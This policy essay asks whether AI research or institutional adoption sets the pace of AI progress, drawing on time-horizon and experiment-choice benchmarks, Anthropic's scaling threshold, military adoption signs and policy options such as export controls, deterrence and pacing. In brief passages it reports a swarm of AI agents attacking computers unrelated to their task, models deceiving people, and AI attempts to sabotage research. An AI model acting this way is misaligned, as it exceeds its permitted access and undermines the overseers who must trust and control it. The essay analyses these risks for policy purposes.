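Companies publish few of these numbers, and the available estimates differ widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them four times as productive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate of 1.6 times. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that a METR study of software developers found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The metrics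 also mostly describe automation that has already happened, and a company that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated.

### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original tests. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 14 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

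The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

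The main flaw is that nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to take over the work. Kokotajlo used to think that full automation of coding would require a horizon of three years at 80% reliability. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months. Revising the threshold in light of a new model is reasonable, but a threshold that moves in response to results can't test the forecast. By August, Lifland and colleagues were unsure whether any finite horizon would correspond to full automation.

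Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR has begun to add tasks that need judgement, and AI does worse on them. When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which didn't surprise Kapoor. The share of such designs that staff find useful could be a better signpost than the time horizon, with a threshold of, for example, half by the end of 2027.

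### Tests of choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments, separately from how well it codes. On each of eight research tasks, the model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

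The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing used, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The same runs therefore support either view, depending on the measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this is a general problem because no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. For a company short of chips, efficiency is the better measure, since doubling it is like doubling the chips available for experiments. Final results are more relevant to whether AI can discover things that people wouldn't.

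TasteVal's main flaw is that its tasks are small and give quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two models roughly halved, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so TasteVal hasn't yet tested invention, and the result doesn't show that AI is behind people. With the recent trend as an input, the AI Futures Project's model gives an 88% chance, up from 51%, that better experiment choice alone would drive an explosion. That calculation assumes that progress on single-chip tasks carries over to the largest experiments, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

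TasteVal also gives the AI its research problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

### Anthropic's threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company meets its threshold for automated research if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

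Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing. A year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, in a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the research.

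A company that waits for benchmarks to prove an acceleration will act late, so including forecasts makes sense for a safety policy. But they also make the threshold a weak signpost, because Anthropic judges its own forecasts and hasn't published enough of them for anyone else to check. The observed numbers are also open to interpretation. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private August report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July. Based on METR's later assessment, Cotra thought in early November that it already had.

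A doubling in the speed of progress is an explosion only if progress keeps accelerating. Someone who expects AI to give research a single boost could also have predicted a doubling, so a fourfold speed-up would be more informative.

### Signs from armies and firms

Adoption takes time on either view, so one slow programme is weak evidence for either. A better test is whether delays shrink as AI improves. If an army took 24 months to put one generation of AI to a new use, 12 months for the next and 6 for the one after, with the same rules and staff, research would be setting the pace even inside the army. If the wait stayed at 24 months until somebody changed the rules, the institution would be setting the pace. The comparison has to be limited to new uses, because replacing one model with another in a working system, as the Pentagon did with Claude, is quick on either view.

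The earliest sign is how long security approval takes. ChatGPT's took months, while the Pentagon's goal is to deploy new models within 30 days. Publishing the median time for all new AI systems would help, but the department would also have to publish how many it later withdrew, since an office can approve software faster by checking less.

Funded programmes are easy to count because they appear in the budget, but they are a late sign. Maven had tens of thousands of users before the Pentagon ordered it to become a programme of record. More programmes might therefore reflect decisions from two years earlier, or only a change in how the department pays for software it already uses.

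Reorganising a unit for show is harder. The Army sets the number of posts in each type of unit, so a headquarters losing 20 of its 100 planning posts because AI agents did the work would be strong evidence. A task force has begun to change how some units work, but the Army hasn't reported results of that kind. Doctrine takes even longer to change. The Army issued new editions of its main operations manual in 2017, 2022 and 2025, so a new edition could confirm that AI had changed how the Army fights but probably wouldn't show when the change began.

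Official surveys give the best measure of AI use by ordinary firms because they don't depend on AI companies' counts of their own customers. Eurostat found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees in the European Union used AI in 2025, up from 8% in 2023. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. It then quickly passed 15%, mostly because the Bureau broadened its question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any part of the business.

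The main flaw in surveys of business AI use is that a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI. It would be better to ask firms whether they have changed their jobs or routines to use AI. If adoption sets the pace, the share of firms that say yes should rise by a few percentage points a year. If AI can soon do whole jobs and fit itself into a business, that share might double within a year.

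### Why revenue and user counts fit both views

Todd's favourite measure is revenue, because it is hard to fake. By Todd's count, revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

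Revenue is a poor way to tell the two paths apart because it rises both when models get better and when customers learn to use the models they have. Someone who expects an explosion can treat the money as proof of rapid progress and as funding for more chips, while someone who expects slow diffusion can attribute it to firms finally adopting year-old coding tools. Revenue could even fall during an explosion if a company moved chips from serving customers to research. User counts have the same problem, and they also include people who log in only once.

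The price of computing is also an ambiguous sign. The cost of renting chips normally falls by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it had risen by 30% in four months. Prices would rise if AI workers became as valuable as people, but also if millions of ordinary customers started using coding agents at the same time.

### An explosion kept inside a company

An intelligence explosion would be hardest to detect if a company kept its best model for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, because testers and customers couldn't use the model. If the explosion came only from better software, it wouldn't need new chips, so satellite images of data centres and records of electricity use wouldn't reveal it.

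Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how a company divides its computing, because a shift from serving customers to running AI for its own research could be a warning. That shift might be small, since in the AI 2027 scenario the fictional company OpenBrain runs its AI researchers on only 6% of its computing. Outsiders can estimate a company's computing from its spending, but not in enough detail to detect a share that small.

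Reporting laws would reveal some of this, mostly to officials. California requires large AI developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state confidential summaries of those assessments, by default every three months. But a company could describe its precautions accurately without saying how fast its research was going. If research were moving at ten times its normal speed, three months would contain two and a half years of normal progress. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments also collect confidential figures on computing use, AI's part in major decisions and attempts by AI to sabotage research.

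An outside evaluator can see more. METR examined the scores of models that Anthropic hadn't released, and such scores could expose a hidden explosion. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company with something to hide could refuse them or redact the evaluators' findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic is willing to have evaluators permanently inside the company, whatever its rivals do. Permanent evaluators could notice a change within days instead of waiting months for the next assessment.

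Even the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, as Anthropic told investors in October. Zinner compared the filings and found that Anthropic added a week later that this had already occurred. Employees could warn the public, but fewer of them would be there to see it if AI had replaced many of the researchers.

If a company released a model it had kept hidden, scores would jump unexpectedly, but the jump wouldn't prove there had been an intelligence explosion. When Anthropic's Mythos scored above the company's earlier trend, Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that help with many long tasks, and faster research. He found the first two most plausible. Outsiders would need the company's internal records to rule those two out.

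### The signs side by side

The suggested thresholds in the table are all for the end of 2027. The signs in the first three rows depend heavily on the same models, so they don't count as three separate pieces of evidence. The research signs could also appear without the adoption ones.

| Sign | If research sets the pace | If adoption sets the pace | Latest reading | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
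| Speed of AI progress | Keeps rising | Levels off after a boost | About twice the old speed at Anthropic, whose own threshold rests partly on forecasts | An outside evaluator finds a fourfold speed-up, or a return to the old speed |
| Time horizons | Judgement improves along with coding | Judgement stays far behind | Still growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, but judgement lags | METR's staff find half of AI-designed tests useful |
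| Choosing experiments | AI also beats experts on large, messy projects | AI's lead is limited to small tasks with quick scores | 2.3 times experts' efficiency | The same lead on experiments near the size of the largest models |
| AI's share of a company's research | Rises, and progress accelerates with it | Rises, but other steps limit progress | Mostly unpublished | Companies report computing use and efficiency gains to governments |
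| Time to security approval | Falls with each better model | Falls only when rules or staffing change | Months for ChatGPT, against a 30-day goal | A median under 30 days with no change in the rules |
| Funded military programmes | Multiply soon after AI improves | Follow the budget calendar | Maven had a deadline of 30 September 2026 to become one | Several new AI programmes get through in under a year |
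| Units and doctrine | Change within months of capable agents | Change over years | Early work with a few Army units | The Army cuts a fifth of a headquarters' planning posts because of AI |
| Official business surveys | Firms reorganise suddenly | Firms reorganise gradually | 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025 | The share of firms that have changed jobs or routines doubles in a year |
| Revenue and user counts | Probably rise | Rise | $16.3 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 | Neither a rise nor a fall would settle much |

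## Protecting a lead or speeding adoption

Governments have to choose priorities before all these signs appear, while they are still unsure what sets the pace. Chip controls take years to have their full effect, and next year's defence budget depends on plans that officials began two years ago.

If research sets the pace, a lead of a few months could determine who gets the most powerful AI first and how carefully they build it. The first priority is then to protect that lead by restricting chip exports and guarding models against theft, and to use some of it to slow down safely. A few months matter much less if adoption sets the pace, and the first priority becomes reforming procurement, training people, organising data and getting ordinary firms to use AI.

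### Using a lead to slow down

Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for safety. An alliance of democracies with a two-year lead could delay an intelligence explosion by, say, six months while researchers checked that they could control the AI, and still be 18 months ahead. He expects that with only a two-month lead, the democracies would race ahead for fear of China. He thinks a safety treaty wouldn't hold, because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other responded.

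The American lead may already be too short for this plan. The Cipher Brief estimated it at three to seven months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it.

Export controls are supposed to lengthen the lead. If a Chinese company's computing power normally triples every year and controls halve it, the company reaches any given level about seven and a half months later. Smuggling and better algorithms would reduce that delay. Controls also encourage China to develop its own chip industry, but new chip factories take years to build, so this side effect matters much less if AGI arrives in 2027 than if AI spreads over decades.

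Theft could erase the lead at once. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. The recipe is harder to protect because an employee can remember its main ideas, whereas the weights are an enormous file, so a company can protect them by limiting how much data leaves its building.

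### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a country could safely build up a decisive lead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that if one country seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that the country would dominate them or lose control of the AI. The rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, by secretly spoiling training runs or even bombing data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none would dare try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

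Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that the threat doesn't cause a war by mistake. They also propose building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside. Under the rest of the strategy, governments would keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, make more chips at home in case of a crisis over Taiwan, and adopt AI in their economies and armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues expect successful adoption to help determine national strength, so their strategy doesn't belong wholly to either side.

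The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. It would have to notice an intelligence explosion that might last only months and use a small share of one company's chips. If it acted on a false alarm, it could start a war over a harmless project. Governments may also hesitate. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

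This strategy also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. Secrecy and well-defended data centres help a country keep its lead, but they make it harder for rivals to see what the country is doing or to stop it later. A frightened rival might therefore attack sooner.

### Putting adoption first

Ding's recommendations focus on the many people who could apply AI rather than the few who invent it. He would train more ordinary AI engineers, including at community colleges, and fund centres that help smaller firms take up new methods. He has also urged American officials not to exaggerate China's abilities. For a machine shop with 40 employees, a two-year-old model is good enough, but the shop needs someone who can connect it to the order book. A longer lead for OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't help the shop find that person.

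The military version of this programme would fix the slow budgets, scattered data and missing training that Steckler, Plumb and Horowitz describe. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy has similar aims.

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, aims both to protect the country's lead and to speed adoption. It identifies slow adoption, especially by large, established organisations, as a bottleneck, and recommends test sites with relaxed rules, training for workers, and a list of Pentagon tasks to automate. It also proposes selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, while tightening controls on exports to adversaries and checking where advanced chips end up. These goals are compatible unless a sale that spreads American technology also helps a rival catch up.

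### Riding out the transition

In RAND's Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled forces, while keeping as many options open as possible. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it. They argue that the race is dangerous because countries expect whichever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

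The idea draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missiles hidden in submarines, for example, meant that neither superpower could expect to win with a surprise attack. Similarly, if power grids and military networks could survive the first AI-enabled attacks, a rival would gain less by reaching AGI first, and the United States would have less reason to panic if it came second.

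This avoids having to predict who will win, but the pace still matters because countermeasures also have to go through procurement. If research moves much faster than procurement, the army must have most of its defences in place before anyone has seen the attacks. It could prepare backup communications and spare parts for the power grid, but it would struggle to prepare for a kind of weapon that nobody has invented yet.

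### Where the priorities conflict

Selling chips to China brings American companies money for research and encourages Chinese developers to keep writing software for American hardware. But Chinese labs can use the chips to build rival models, which shrinks the American lead.

Congress has recently moved towards tighter controls. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that lawmakers might add three chip measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that the president might have no choice but to bargain. A day later, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the measures. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips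 to China for at least 18 months, though the government could still allow sales of the previous-generation H200 case by case.

An 18-month ban starting in January 2027 would last until mid-2028, covering the whole year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. But if AI transforms economies over decades, the ban could expire before it had much effect, while China's effort to replace American chips continued.

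Secrecy causes a similar conflict. A company can protect a model by keeping it on a few isolated computers and limiting who has access, but this prevents hospitals and armies from adopting it. Hendrycks and colleagues call balancing security and productivity a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no purely technical solution. Publishing a model's weights makes adoption easy, but the company can't take them back.

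Rivals can also learn from a model whose weights stay secret. They ask it many questions and train their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that rivals can do this with public versions of the models the Pentagon uses, without breaking into its systems. A company could prevent this by not releasing its best models, but it would lose customers and some of the revenue that pays for research.

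Fast military adoption also spreads unreliable systems faster. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says the war against Iran made clear that AI is now central to American warfighting. Yet *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible AI use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. When every command uses the same model, a flaw in it can reach all of them at once. Faster research makes the problem worse, because testers have to start again with each new model.

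### The dispute over pacing in autumn 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. People who put adoption first would try to speed up those institutions, but Amodei has since concluded that AI companies should also slow down.

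*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

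Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of that time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He argues that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

The Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. Karpf (2026), another critic, asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei.

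"Unilateral disarmament" fairly describes a country that slows down alone and does nothing about its rivals, but it fits Amodei's plan less well. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause and calls for the United States to maintain export controls. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) notes that Amodei asks Congress to pass three chip-control bills. But a law that slowed only American companies would still reduce the country's lead.

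The new essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects of this and of two steps that Anthropic is taking by itself:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher; 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
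| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the explosion | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively |
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |

A two-month delay would use up 29% of a seven-month lead or 67% of a three-month lead, and a five-month delay would exceed the three-month lead entirely. However, if Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models, slower American progress would slow them down too. Soldiers get new models late, so the delay would also affect them late.

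Anthropic's 14-day wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". The delay may be substantial for the company's business, but research continues during it, so Lifland expects it to gain only days. He admits his model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

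Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and that the United States therefore needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious about an agreement, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

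*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation, describes such an agreement. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence together, so the plan deliberately gives up the large lead Aschenbrenner wants.

The plan allows a lot of adoption. Rodriguez and Cox describe a ban on runaway intelligence explosions that still allows very fast economic growth and spreads the technology's power widely. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." A decade would also give armies and firms time to use the AI they already had.

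The agreement would depend on inspectors catching anyone who cheated. They could look for large data centres but would find it harder to detect a better algorithm running on chips a government had hidden. If one side secretly restarted its research, the honest side could lose quickly. Aschenbrenner considers this danger decisive. Lifland thinks the danger of racing is greater, and his fallback plan would still need some lead over China.

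### The cost of choosing wrongly

| First priority | If research sets the pace | If adoption sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the lead: control chips, guard weights and use the lead to slow down | The leading country gains months to make its AI safe | It loses sales and neglects training while a rival puts ordinary AI to better use |
| Speed adoption: reform procurement, train people, organise data and spread AI widely | Forces receive outdated models, and a rival may copy or steal the research before anyone can make the AI safe | Firms and armed forces grow stronger over many years |

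Losing control of a superintelligent AI may be a worse mistake than neglecting training, because there may be no second chance. A country that neglects training can start again a few years later, though it may have lost markets or a war by then.

As a hypothetical example, wrongly putting adoption first might do 10 units of harm, and wrongly putting the lead first might do 2. If p is the chance that research sets the pace, the expected harm is 10p from putting adoption first and 2(1 − p) from putting the lead first. These are equal when p is one in six, so a government should protect the lead first if it thinks the chance is higher than that. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would rise to one in two.

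People who expect slow diffusion would dispute the 10 as well as the probability. They might also point out that even when research does set the pace, protecting a lead could provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Including that risk would raise the threshold.

### Measures that make sense either way

A government can avoid part of this choice by starting with measures that would help whichever process sets the pace:

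- Build secure data centres for military AI. They would protect the best models from theft and give soldiers access to them on classified networks, where a shortage of computers now slows adoption.
- Pay for more independent testing. Outside evaluators could warn of an acceleration inside a company, and their results could help an army decide which models to trust. Both sides in the joint Asterisk article support outside auditing.
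- Strengthen the cyber defences of utilities and military communications, as the Robot Insurgency players suggested. Ordinary criminals already attack such systems with AI.
- Write contracts and connect networks so that users can replace a model quickly. An army could then adopt better models sooner and remove one that proved dangerous.
- Set aside emergency money that officials can spend before the next budget. If research suddenly accelerated, they could buy defences at once, and in ordinary years they could keep a successful pilot alive until regular funding began.
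- Keep a line open to Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praises the White House for steps towards such a hotline in September 2026. It would cost little and could help stop an accident between automated forces from becoming a war.

Some of these measures still require officials to set priorities. A secure data centre has a limited number of chips, for example, so officials would have to decide whether to use them to test the newest model or to run an older one that soldiers rely on.
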